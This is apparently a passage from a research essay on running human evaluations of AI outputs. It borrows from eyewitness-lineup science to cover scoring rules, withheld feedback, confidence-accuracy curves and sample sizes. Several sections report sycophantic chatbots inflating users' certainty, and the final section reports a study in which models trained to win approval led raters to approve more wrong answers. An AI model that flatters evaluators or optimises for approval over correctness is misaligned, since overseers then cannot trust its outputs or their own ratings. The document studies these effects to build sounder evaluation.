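$$\text{certain: } 9p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 8p \qquad \text{75\%: } 4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p \qquad \text{unsure: } 2$$

A student who has no idea, so that $p$ is one half, expects $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for honestly reporting 50%. Claiming certainty pays best for every $p$ of one half or more. No student needs a $p$ below one half, because a student who thinks a verdict is probably wrong can switch to the opposite one.

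Wen and colleagues knew this. They wanted to discourage unsure answers, and they warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities. The scheme was the same for programs written before and after the model's training, so a change in confidence between the two could still be meaningful. But we can't tell from the 100% answers how often the students felt certain. Wen and colleagues also counted 50% answers as rejections, so anyone reusing the data should separate these unsure answers from the actual rejections.

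A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for predictions under which people expect to earn most by stating the probability they really believe. One common version deducts an amount that depends on the square of the error. With the same top and bottom payments as the students had, and with $r$ as the stated confidence, it would be:

$$\text{pay if right} = 9 - 8(1-r)^2 \qquad \text{pay if wrong} = 9 - 8r^2$$

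The table shows what a rater with a 75% chance of being right would earn under each scheme.

| Stated confidence | Wen and colleagues: right / wrong | Expected pay | Proper rule: right / wrong | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 / $1 | **$7.00** | $9 / $1 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 / $2 | $3.50 | $8.50 / $4.50 | **$7.50** |
| 50% | $2 / $2 | $2.00 | $7 / $7 | $7.00 |

Under the proper rule, raters can expect to earn the most by reporting their true confidence. The drawback is that a rater who never opens the program can answer 50% every time and collect $7, only $2 less than a rater who does the work and is always right. A different proper rule could reduce that $7, but not below $5 if certainty still pays $9 when right and $1 when wrong. A rater who is guessing can expect $5 by claiming certainty, so an honest 50% has to pay at least that much.

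A reasonable compromise is to pay raters a fair fixed wage for their time and use the proper rule to set a modest bonus. The designer can calculate the bonus over many items and deduct from the amount earned so far for confident mistakes, which rewards careful work more without raising the payment for "unsure". Using many items also helps with cautious raters, who might otherwise understate their confidence to avoid a bad result on any one of them.

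The bonus can depend only on items with known answers, because other verdicts can't be scored. Raters should know that some items have known answers, but not which ones. They should receive the bonus only after the project ends, because paying it after each item would show them whether their verdict was right.

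## Withholding feedback while ratings are collected

Raters can learn what others think of their verdicts from a bonus paid after each item, a supervisor's thanks, a score on a screen or a friendly reply from the model. This feedback comes too late to change the verdict it follows, but in eyewitness experiments, feedback changed how sure people were and even how sure they remembered having been at the time.

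### What a confirming remark does to a witness

In experiments published in 1998, the psychologists Wells and Bradfield had people pick a face from a lineup that did not include the culprit, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter then told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect," told others that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and told the rest nothing. Everyone then reported how certain they had been when they chose. Those who had been praised remembered being more certain and having a better view of the culprit. Most people said the feedback had not affected their answers, but Wixted and Wells report that it affected these people as much as those who said it had.

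Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later*, combined 20 published studies with about 7,000 participants in total and found that praise raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, reports from the same analysis that 6% of mistaken witnesses reported confidence of 80% or more without feedback, compared with 29% after praise. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Wright and Skagerberg (2007), in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect, and found that learning this changed their answers.

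Delaying feedback doesn't seem to stop it from inflating people's memory of how confident they were. Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, tested 253 students who had all picked an innocent person. Among those questioned on the same day, remembered confidence averaged 37% without feedback and 64% after praise. Among those who returned two days later, it averaged 44% without feedback and 71% for students who heard the praise only then. Praise clearly still had an effect after the delay, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from waiting. Delaying feedback therefore protects the ratings a project has already stored, but the feedback can still distort how raters later remember their confidence.

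In another experiment by Wells and Bradfield, witnesses spent three minutes thinking privately about how confident they were and how good their view had been before they heard any feedback. This largely erased the feedback's effect, perhaps because it gave them an opinion of their own to remember. Smalarz had witnesses answer similar questions on video before they were praised, but this made no detectable difference to how other people later judged their testimony. Recording a rater's confidence immediately preserves a first answer that feedback hasn't influenced, but it may not stop later comments from affecting the rater.

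### Why confidence becomes less informative

Praise raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, so the gap in confidence between them narrows. If it raised everyone's confidence equally, confident witnesses would still be right more often than hesitant ones. Smalarz describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videotaped testimony and decided whom to believe. They believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of both when the witnesses had been praised.

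In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) used feedback very similar to what a rating page might display. Their 1,565 participants watched a video of four football fans attacking a man, then saw four lineups, two of them without a culprit. After each response, the screen showed a randomly chosen message, either positive ("You did very well! This matches what most people answered.") or negative ("This is unexpected. Most people gave a different answer."). Participants then rated their confidence. The table shows how often it was above 70%.

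| Response | After the negative message | After the positive message |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit (right) | 39% | 60% |
| Picked an innocent suspect (wrong) | 18% | 50% |
| Picked a filler (wrong) | 11% | 35% |
| Rejected a lineup without the culprit (right) | 18% | 46% |
| Rejected a lineup with the culprit (wrong) | 15% | 44% |

Among people who had picked the culprit, high confidence was about one and a half times as common after the positive message as after the negative one. Among those who had picked an innocent suspect, it was almost three times as common. As a result, high-confidence identifications of a suspect were right 77% of the time after the positive message and 87% after the negative one. Everyone received one of the two messages, so these figures don't compare either with no feedback.

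Bell and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how people had reached their decisions. They estimated that people detected the culprit in 30% of the lineups that included one, whichever message followed. When people detected nothing and no face stood out, they guessed at a face 54% of the time before the negative message and 56% before the positive one, a difference that chance could explain. This was expected, since a message cannot change a choice already made, and it shows that the model can separate changes in confidence from changes in decisions.

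The messages had the most influence on people who were guessing. High confidence was 72% as likely after the negative message as after the positive one when a choice came from detecting the culprit, but only 24% as likely when it came from guessing. If raters respond the same way, feedback will distort their confidence most on the questions they find hardest.

Agreement with other raters was random here, but it would not be in a real project. If most raters are usually right, someone who learns that the others agree has a good reason to feel more confident. But the developer already has the other raters' verdicts, so giving extra weight to confident raters would count the majority's opinion twice.

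### Where raters get feedback

Raters can receive feedback from many sources, and a designer can control some of them better than others.

| Source | Best option | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on known-answer items | Delay | Release them after the whole batch of ratings is complete. |
| Agreement with other raters | Delay | Hide other people's verdicts until then. |
| Bonuses | Delay | Pay the normal wage on time and the bonus at the end. |
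| Dashboards | Remove | Show how many tasks a rater has finished, but no accuracy score or ranking. |
| Supervisors' remarks about verdicts | Remove | Answer questions about the rules in writing, to all raters at once. Log any remark that slips through. |
| Requests to redo an item | Remove | Send the item to a different rater. |
| The model's praise or agreement in a conversation | Usually only record | Save the conversation and what the rater thought before it began. |

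Requests to redo an item belong on the list because people can infer feedback that nobody states. Smalarz points out that witnesses can infer they picked the suspect when they hear that the police have charged him. A rater who gets an item back will probably conclude that the first verdict was wrong. Supervisors can still thank raters for finishing on time, but telling them "you have a good eye for bugs" gives them feedback on their verdicts.

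Research on annotators, who label data for training AI systems, gives some indirect evidence about how outside opinions affect raters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators made more than 7,000 judgements on subjective questions, some with a language model's suggested labels in front of them. The suggestions did not make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate models, the models scored much better than against labels people had chosen unaided. The annotators saw the suggestions before choosing their labels, so the experiment shows the effect of seeing another opinion too early, but not the effect of feedback afterwards.

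Confidence can also rise with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelling attempts at social influence became faster and felt more competent and confident as they worked. If raters' confidence in a new model's outputs rises over a month, they may just have become used to the task. Showing old and new models' outputs in random order throughout the project avoids mistaking the effect of practice for a difference between the models.

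### Praise from the model under test

The model's replies are hard to control because they are often part of what the rater has to judge. Suppose a rater suggests that a program crashes because of a date format, and the model replies "Great catch!" and changes the format. The rater becomes more confident in the diagnosis, and therefore in the repair, but the model may only have gone along with the suggestion.

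Raters who know that developers train models to please people may still be influenced when a model agrees with them. In *When Snitches Corroborate*, people who had wrongly identified somebody later heard that an informant with something to gain had supported their choice. This affected their confidence as much as hearing that the suspect had confessed.

Recent experiments on agreeable AI have mostly measured people's confidence in their own opinions, not in a verdict about the AI's work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) ran two studies with 1,604 people in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI, and those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose AI did not. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and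 overconfidence*, 2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their political views.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a task with a right answer. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, people guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the chatbot gave random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. The fall was appropriate, since most people's guesses were still wrong.

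Batista and Griffiths explain how an agreeable chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Someone who thinks the rule is "increase by two" may get the example 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. If the chatbot always picks examples to suit the person's guess, then on average they bring people no closer to the truth:

$$\text{average of } p(h \mid d_0, d_1) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

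Here $h$ is a possible rule, $d_0$ is the original example and $d_1$ is the chatbot's. The average is over many people with different guesses. Each person nevertheless becomes surer of their own guess, because they assume the examples are a fair sample.

Two other studies suggest that ordinary agreeable models do less harm than this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as forecasting share prices or dividing money. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but talking to it still moved people away from that leaning on average. In tasks with a right answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised certainty by 0.14, so at least some of the added certainty was justified. A more agreeable version of the AI did not move people away from their initial leanings.

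In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. Confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version.

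The accurate version also received lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three, and lower ratings for trust than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user pressed each version to accept wrong answers. The accurate version's final answer was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. People didn't rate the two versions' answers in that test, so we can't conclude that they preferred wrong answers. Still, a developer that relies on users' satisfaction could choose the less accurate model.

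The difference between these results may depend on whether the AI gave people anything new to consider. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI raised arguments people might have missed, while Batista and Griffiths's mostly returned examples that fitted their guesses. When raters chat with a model, the designer should therefore record what new fact or test each reply contributed and whether it agreed with the rater. A second rater who has not seen the conversation can then judge the finished program. If the designer is testing the conversation itself, a second rater can read the transcript, since compliments addressed to someone else will probably influence them less.

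### Separating training from measurement

If feedback is withheld, raters may go on making a mistake that a single correction would have fixed. The people who received random examples in the number task show how useful new information can be. But raters learn much more from feedback when it includes evidence about the question. A rater who reads "This program fails when the list is empty, and here is the test" learns what to check next time. "Correct" is less useful even when it is true, because the rater may have rejected the program for the wrong reason. "Most raters agreed with you" may contain no information about the program.

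Even informative feedback may not teach people how confident to be. Rath's fingerprint students did not become better calibrated when they were told immediately that they had chosen a filler. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment with 704 people, some of whom used an AI assistant and received feedback meant to help them monitor their thinking. The feedback did not significantly improve how well they predicted their test scores or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A designer should therefore test raters after training rather than assume it worked.

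A schedule that allows for both learning and measurement has four stages:

1. **Train with feedback.** Raters judge practice items and then see the verified answer, with the reason for it. The items should include persuasive wrong outputs that most people approve, and none of them should appear again later.
2. **Test without feedback.** Raters judge new known-answer items. This shows whether they are ready to start and gives a baseline for their accuracy and confidence.
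3. **Measure without feedback.** Raters judge the real outputs, with known-answer items mixed in. Nobody comments on their verdicts.
4. **Release the results.** Once the batch is complete and the ratings are locked, raters see their scores and the explanations. Any further ratings belong to a new batch, with new known-answer items.

Long projects can repeat the schedule in short batches. A project with 2,000 outputs might use four batches of 500, so a misunderstanding affects at most a quarter of the work. If the project compares two models, each batch should contain outputs from both. Otherwise, a model that appears only in later batches may score differently because the raters have improved.

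Some problems are serious enough that the designer must act before all the ratings are collected. If raters have misunderstood a rule, the designer should stop the batch, explain the rule to everyone and treat later ratings as a new batch. If only one rater is doing badly, the designer can use a criterion set in advance to stop assigning that person work. Correcting the rater privately and continuing would mix ratings made before and after feedback.

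### Penalties for disagreeing with the majority

Some projects might treat disagreement with other raters as a sign of poor work. This is reasonable for easy questions, where a rater who often disagrees may be careless, but on hard questions it can penalize raters who find mistakes that others miss.

Suppose a program has a hidden fault, and each of five other raters has a 70% chance of missing it and approving the program. If they judge independently, the chance that most of them approve is

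$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 84\%.$$

A sixth rater has found the fault and is certain of it. They will disagree with the majority 84% of the time if they reject the program, but only 16% if they approve it. A rater who could lose work for disagreeing therefore has a reason to approve a program they know is faulty.

Raters can learn to predict each other's ratings even when nobody intends to teach them to. A rater who is warned after correctly rejecting an output may start asking what the others will think instead of whether the output works. Signs that an answer will be popular, such as a confident explanation or a neat layout, then become more useful to the rater than running another test. Feedback on agreement strengthens this habit each time the rater predicts the others correctly.

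The ratings will then look better while becoming less accurate. If 100 raters judged the faulty program honestly, about 70 would approve it and 30 would reject it. If 24 of those 30 learned to follow the majority, agreement with the majority would rise from 70% to 94%, while the share of correct verdicts would fall from 30% to 6%. The developer would also see less of the disagreement that might have prompted someone to check the program again.

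Disagreement among raters is more useful as a reason to send an output to an expert than as a basis for judging a rater. Decisions about a rater's pay or future work should depend on items with known answers, including some that most raters get wrong. Designers must establish those answers by running tests or checking sources. If they use a majority vote of earlier raters instead, raters will still score well by predicting the majority.

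## Testing whether the protocol worked

The source-guessing check can show that raters recognised a model, and the mock-witness test can show that one output stood out. A designer needs known-answer items to measure how much either problem harmed the verdicts.

### Drawing the curve

Suppose a group of raters judges 1,000 items one at a time, 500 known to be correct and 500 known to be wrong. The raters give their confidence with each verdict. A second, comparable group judges the same items, but these raters see a message praising each verdict before they say how sure they are. The table shows hypothetical results.

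| Confidence in the approval | Clean protocol: right / wrong approvals | Accuracy | Contaminated protocol: right / wrong approvals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 240 / 10 | **96%** | 260 / 90 | **74%** |
| Medium | 100 / 80 | 56% | 90 / 35 | 72% |
| Low | 60 / 60 | 50% | 50 / 25 | 67% |
| All approvals | 400 / 150 | 73% | 400 / 150 | 73% |

The accuracy columns are CAC curves in table form. The designer calculates accuracy at each confidence level by dividing the correct approvals by all approvals of outputs under test. For the clean protocol at high confidence, accuracy is 240 / (240 + 10), or 96%.

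Both groups approved the same numbers of right and wrong outputs, so a designer who checked only overall accuracy would see no difference. But praise moved 80 wrong approvals into the high-confidence row. If the developer releases only outputs that raters approve with high confidence, about 1 in 25 releases is faulty under the clean protocol and about 1 in 4 under the contaminated one.

Low-confidence approvals under the clean protocol are right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The set contains equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, so a rater who approved 30% of them at random would approve about 150 of each. Chance accuracy therefore equals the share of correct outputs in the set. Wixted and Wells reanalysed one experiment in which about 67% of the lineups contained the culprit, so random choices of a suspect would have been right about 67% of the time. This is also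 why nobody should expect approvals made with 10% confidence to be right 10% of the time. The curve shows how accuracy changes as confidence rises, so raters can report their confidence on any ordered scale.

### Decoy choices and rejections

If raters see each output among decoys, the curve excludes their choices of decoys, just as it excludes choices of fillers in a lineup. It also excludes rejections, because it describes only approvals. Both still provide evidence about the output under test, and the designer can count them separately to learn what they indicate.

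Suppose raters see 500 sets in which the output under test is correct and 500 in which it is wrong. They pick a decoy in 60 of the first group and 180 of the second. After a decoy choice, the chance that the output under test is correct is 60 / 240, or 25%, down from 50%. When Wixted and Wells did this calculation for one lineup experiment, rejections and filler choices both lowered the probability that the suspect was guilty, but neither was as informative as an identification of the suspect. Confident rejections were more informative than hesitant ones. The pattern for filler choices was less clear, perhaps because few witnesses chose a filler with high confidence.

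A designer should count false approvals directly rather than copy the lineup researchers' shortcut of dividing all the choices from culprit-absent lineups by the number of faces, which works only if the lineup is fair. Suppose the output under test is wrong, and raters pick it 100 times and its three decoys 60 times in total. Dividing 160 by four gives only 40 false approvals, while the direct count gives the true 100 and also shows that the output under test stood out from the decoys.

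### When fewer outputs are correct in use

Known-answer sets often contain equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, but real work may not. Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*, give the formula for adjusting the result:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p \times H}{p \times H + (1-p) \times F}$$

Here $p$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $H$ is the share of correct outputs that raters approve with high confidence, and $F$ is the share of wrong outputs that they approve with high confidence. Under the clean protocol, $H$ is 240 / 500, or 48%, and $F$ is 10 / 500, or 2%. Under the contaminated protocol, $H$ is 52% and $F$ is 18%.

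Now suppose that only 20% of the outputs are correct in use. Among 1,000 outputs, 200 are correct and 800 are wrong.

| High-confidence approvals | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48% of 200 = 96 | 52% of 200 = 104 |
| Wrong | 2% of 800 = 16 | 18% of 800 = 144 |
| Accuracy | 96 / 112 = **86%** | 104 / 248 = **42%** |

The raters are as good at judging as before, but they now see more wrong outputs, so they have more chances to approve one. Under the contaminated protocol, most of their confident approvals are mistakes. The calculation assumes $H$ and $F$ stay the same. If real questions are harder than the known-answer items, accuracy will be even lower.

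The designer also has to estimate $p$. If an expert thoroughly checks 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds 20 correct, $p$ could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which would put the clean protocol's accuracy between 78% and 91%.

Wixted and Wells point out that police can raise the share of lineup suspects who are guilty by requiring some evidence before putting anyone in a lineup. In a national survey, more than a third of American crime investigators said they needed no evidence to do so. A developer can similarly raise the share of correct outputs by screening them with automatic tests before raters see them. If the tests removed half of the 800 wrong outputs and none of the correct ones, accuracy would rise from 86% to 92% under the clean protocol and from 42% to 59% under the contaminated one. The real gain would probably be smaller, since wrong outputs that pass the tests may also be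 harder for raters to catch.

### Switching components on and off

A designer who finds a curve like the contaminated one needs to know which part of the protocol failed. One way to find out is to switch each protection on or off at random for each rater, which gives 16 possible combinations if there are four protections. To measure the effect of hiding model names, the designer compares all the raters who saw names with all those who didn't, regardless of which other protections were on. Each rater therefore contributes to all four comparisons.

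| Protection switched off | Pattern that suggests contamination |
|---|---|
| Hiding model names | Raters approve more of the favoured model's outputs, right and wrong alike. With false names, the extra approvals follow the name. |
| Withholding the model's arguments | First verdicts move towards approval, and wrong outputs gain about as much as correct ones. If correct outputs gain much more, the arguments are helping. |
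| Withholding feedback | The verdict before each message stays the same, but confidence rises, especially in wrong approvals. |
| Using fair alternatives | Choices move from decoys to the output under test, even when it is wrong, while the number of "none" answers hardly changes. |

The 74% in the example isn't enough to identify the cause. Showing model names could also turn some rejections into confident approvals and produce the same 260 right and 90 wrong high-confidence approvals. Total approvals would then rise, whereas praise after the verdict left them at 550.

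Discriminability helps to separate these cases. The designer calculates it from all the verdicts, whatever the confidence:

$$d' = z(\text{share of correct outputs approved}) - z(\text{share of wrong outputs approved})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example, raters approved 80% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones under both protocols, so both have a $d'$ of 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. If $d'$ falls after a change to the protocol, raters have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If $d'$ stays the same but approvals rise, they have only become more willing to approve outputs.

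Assigning each rater to one feedback condition for the whole experiment is safest. Bell and colleagues gave every participant both positive and negative messages, and acknowledge that a message about one lineup may have influenced responses to the next. Showing model names creates a similar problem, because a rater who has seen them may learn to recognise each model's style. The designer can more easily show arguments for some items and not others, then compare each rater's verdicts with and without them.

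The experiment can also test whether one protection's effect depends on another, for example whether names matter more when raters can see the argument. Detecting this kind of dependence takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an effect of the same size from one protection alone.

### How many ratings are enough

Lindsay and Mah give a figure of 214 people per group for detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 20%. In a rating experiment, the equivalent is 214 independent judgements of wrong outputs for each version of the protocol, because a false approval can only happen when the output is wrong. If half the outputs are correct, each version needs 428 judgements in total.

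The contamination in the worked example raised high-confidence false approvals from 2% to 18% of wrong outputs, and about 60 wrong outputs per protocol would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% as reliably would take more than 1,100, and with 500 the designer would have slightly less than an even chance. The smaller rise still matters because it would lower the accuracy of high-confidence approvals from 86% to 75% when only 20% of outputs are correct.

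A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a protocol is clean. Reporting the range of plausible results is more useful. Ten false approvals in 500 are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 3.6%, which puts the clean protocol's accuracy in use between about 77% and 93%.

As with guesses about the source, judgements by the same rater usually aren't independent. If $N$ judgements come from raters who each make $m$ of them, and $r$ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater, they are worth roughly

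$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Suppose 20 raters each judge 50 wrong outputs and the correlation is 0.05. Their 1,000 judgements are worth about 290. If each rater judges 100 outputs instead, the total doubles but its worth rises only to about 340. Doubling the number of raters raises it to 580. Lindsay and Mah suggest that laboratories pool their participants to get large enough samples, and teams within a company could do the same if they all used one protocol.

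Outputs can cause the same problem as raters. If several people judge each item, one persuasive program might account for all ten false approvals. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, used human raters to check an automated judge on 60 responses. The raters didn't know which model had written each response, and they rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5. *ProactBench* estimated the uncertainty in its results by repeatedly resampling the items. This accounts for chance in the choice of items, but a full estimate should also resample the raters.

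### Mistakes in the answer key

The recorded answers to known-answer items are sometimes wrong. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) points out that its reference labels come from fallible people, so a model's measured accuracy is perhaps better understood as agreement with those people. A few wrong labels can distort the top of a CAC curve.

If ten of the 500 outputs marked wrong are really correct, raters under the clean protocol would confidently approve about five of them, since they confidently approve 48% of correct outputs. About half of the protocol's ten high-confidence errors would then be errors in the answer key.

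Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose 20 wrong outputs were persuasive enough to fool the experts who wrote the key, and raters confidently approve 18 of them. All 18 approvals are scored as right. In fact, 222 approvals are right and 28 are wrong, so accuracy is 89% instead of 96%. Nobody is likely to notice, because the raters' answers match the key.

The designer should recheck every item on which a confident rater disagrees with the answer key, and a random sample of the items on which confident raters agree with it. Checking only the disagreements would miss errors in the key that make raters look more accurate than they are. The person rechecking an item shouldn't know the key's answer or the raters' answers.

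### Separating detection from guessing

A CAC curve doesn't show how raters reached their verdicts. Bell and colleagues' lineup confidence model tries to work this out for witnesses. It assumes that a witness looking at a lineup with the culprit in it detects him with probability $d_P$. If that fails, the witness picks the suspect with probability $b$ because he stands out. If that doesn't happen either, the witness guesses at a face with probability $g$, and otherwise rejects the lineup. In a culprit-absent lineup, the witness first has a chance $d_A$ of detecting that the culprit is missing, and after that the steps are the same. With six faces, this gives:

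$$P(\text{picks culprit}) = d_P + (1-d_P)\left[b + (1-b)\frac{g}{6}\right]$$

$$P(\text{picks innocent suspect}) = (1-d_A)\left[b + (1-b)\frac{g}{6}\right]$$

In the experiment, the estimates were about 30% for $d_P$, 6% for $d_A$, 6% for $b$ and 55% for $g$. The formulas predict that witnesses pick the culprit 40% of the time and an innocent suspect 14% of the time, close to the observed rates. By this account, about a quarter of the correct identifications came from guessing or from a face that stood out.

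The model also estimates how often each route leads to low, moderate or high confidence. Detection produced high confidence more often than guessing did. So did picking a suspect who stood out, which helps explain why unfair lineups produce confident mistakes. The estimates also suggest why confidence in a rejection is less informative than confidence in an identification. Witnesses detected the culprit's presence much more often than his absence, so most rejections came from people who had detected nothing.

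A designer could try fitting the model to ratings in which each output under test appears among decoys. With four outputs in a set, the 6 in the formulas becomes a 4. Then $d_P$ would measure how often raters recognise a correct output, and $b$ how often they pick the output under test because it stands out. The feedback experiment is an encouraging test of the model, but it used faces, and ratings of AI outputs may violate some of the model's assumptions.

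One of the model's assumptions is that a witness who detects nothing is equally likely to guess any face, but a rater often has partial knowledge. A rater who finds the faults in two decoys and guesses between the two remaining outputs would pick the output under test half the time, and the model's estimates of detection or bias would wrongly include some of that knowledge.

The model also uses the same $b$ for guilty and innocent suspects. Bell and colleagues made this reasonable by filming two versions of the crime, so that each actor was guilty for some participants and innocent for others. A designer can sometimes do the same by using the same output with different questions. For example, a program that rounds prices down is correct if the customer asked for that and wrong if the customer wanted the nearest cent. Otherwise, wrong outputs may stand out for different reasons than correct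 ones, and a single $b$ won't describe either group.

The model won't work for outputs that raters judge one at a time, because "approve" and "reject" don't provide enough information to separate bias from guessing. It also needs a lot of data. Even with 6,260 responses, Bell and colleagues grouped confidence into only three levels. For most projects, the randomised experiment is probably a better use of the same ratings.

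### When raters can barely tell right from wrong

Researchers disagree about whether a clean procedure is enough to make confident witnesses accurate. Wixted and Wells expected high-confidence identifications from pristine lineups to stay accurate even when the witness had a poor view of the culprit. Semmler and colleagues suggest this could happen because people who had a poor view know their memory is weak, and so require a closer match before they say they are sure. A poor view would then lead to fewer confident identifications, but about the same proportion of them would be right.

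Much of the evidence fits this account. Semmler and colleagues reviewed experiments that varied how long witnesses saw the culprit, how much attention they paid, whether a weapon was present and how much time passed before the lineup. These factors hardly affected the accuracy of high-confidence identifications. The police study in Houston also found high estimated accuracy, although conditions there were probably poor. A survey of the same robbery division's cases from the year before found that 73.5% involved a weapon and that the median delay was two and a half weeks.

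Kara Moore and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. In their study, 1,055 people, 842 of them children, watched a theft on a virtual reality headset. The two thieves were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Everyone then saw one lineup with a culprit and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Discriminability was very low, with $d'$ between 0.14 and 0.66 depending on age and viewing time.

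At the highest level of confidence, 22 children picked the culprit, and 102 picked somebody from a culprit-absent lineup. Dividing the 102 by the six faces in a lineup gives an estimated 17 or so identifications of an innocent suspect, so confident identifications of a suspect were right about 56% of the time, when chance was 50%. Adults made only eight choices at the highest level, none of them the culprit, so the researchers couldn't plot adults' accuracy at that level.

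Moore and colleagues also list earlier studies in which confident witnesses were less accurate than Wixted and Wells's claim implies. In one, $d'$ was about 0.30 when the culprit was far away, and in another it was about 0.57 when the view was poor. Some of the exceptions are mild, because Moore and colleagues count any accuracy below 95% as a failure. In one such study, confident children aged four to six were right 87% of the time.

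Their own experiment is limited evidence about raters. Young children are often overconfident, so their results may not apply to raters, who are adults. The picture in the headset may have been less clear than an ordinary video, and the two thieves may have divided people's attention. The adults' reluctance to claim high confidence even fits Semmler's account.

The two sides partly agree. Moore and colleagues quote Mickes and Wixted as accepting that the link between confidence and accuracy must break down when discriminability is low enough. Nobody has established how low that is, or how often real witnesses' discriminability falls below that level.

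For raters, confidence seems to lose most of its value well before $d'$ reaches zero. Under the clean protocol in the worked example, raters gave high-confidence approval to 2% of wrong outputs and 48% of correct ones. Suppose that other raters have a $d'$ of 0.3 and also confidently approve 2% of wrong outputs. In the standard model, where both kinds of output vary equally around their averages, they would confidently approve only about 4% of correct ones. Their confident approvals would be right 66% of the time if half the outputs were correct, and 33% of the time if only 20% were.

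Raters couldn't fix this by being stricter about when they report high confidence. To reach 96% accuracy, they would have to reserve it for outputs more than ten standard deviations more convincing than the average wrong one. Such outputs would almost never occur, so perfectly calibrated raters would almost never report high confidence.

Blinding, fair alternatives and withheld feedback can keep a protocol from distorting raters' judgments, but they can't help raters who don't know enough to tell correct items from wrong ones. Police rarely know how good a witness's memory is, but a designer can measure raters' ability to tell the items apart, $d'$, before the project starts. The designer should measure it separately for each type of question, because a steep confidence-accuracy curve on easy questions can hide a flat one on hard questions. With 500 correct and 500 wrong items, an estimate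 of 0.3 would be accurate to within about 0.16. If $d'$ is that low, the developer should stop relying on these raters' confidence for that type of question.

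## Where the lineup comparison fails for persuasive AI systems

Raters with a very low $d'$ are close to guessing. They can do worse than chance if a developer has trained a model to win approval, because the training favours convincing answers, including some that are wrong.

### Training a model to win approval

In 2024 Wen and colleagues published the first systematic study of this problem with human raters. They trained small language models to score well on an automatic stand-in for human approval, then compared how raters judged outputs from before and after the training. For reading questions they tried two stand-ins, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programs, the stand-in was whether a program passed the two simplest of its official tests. This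 was close to what raters would approve, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading questions. They saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial phase, including some who blindly agreed with the model.

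| Task and stand-in | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Raters' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models barely improved at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena stand-in. In the first row of the table, raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of the outputs, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

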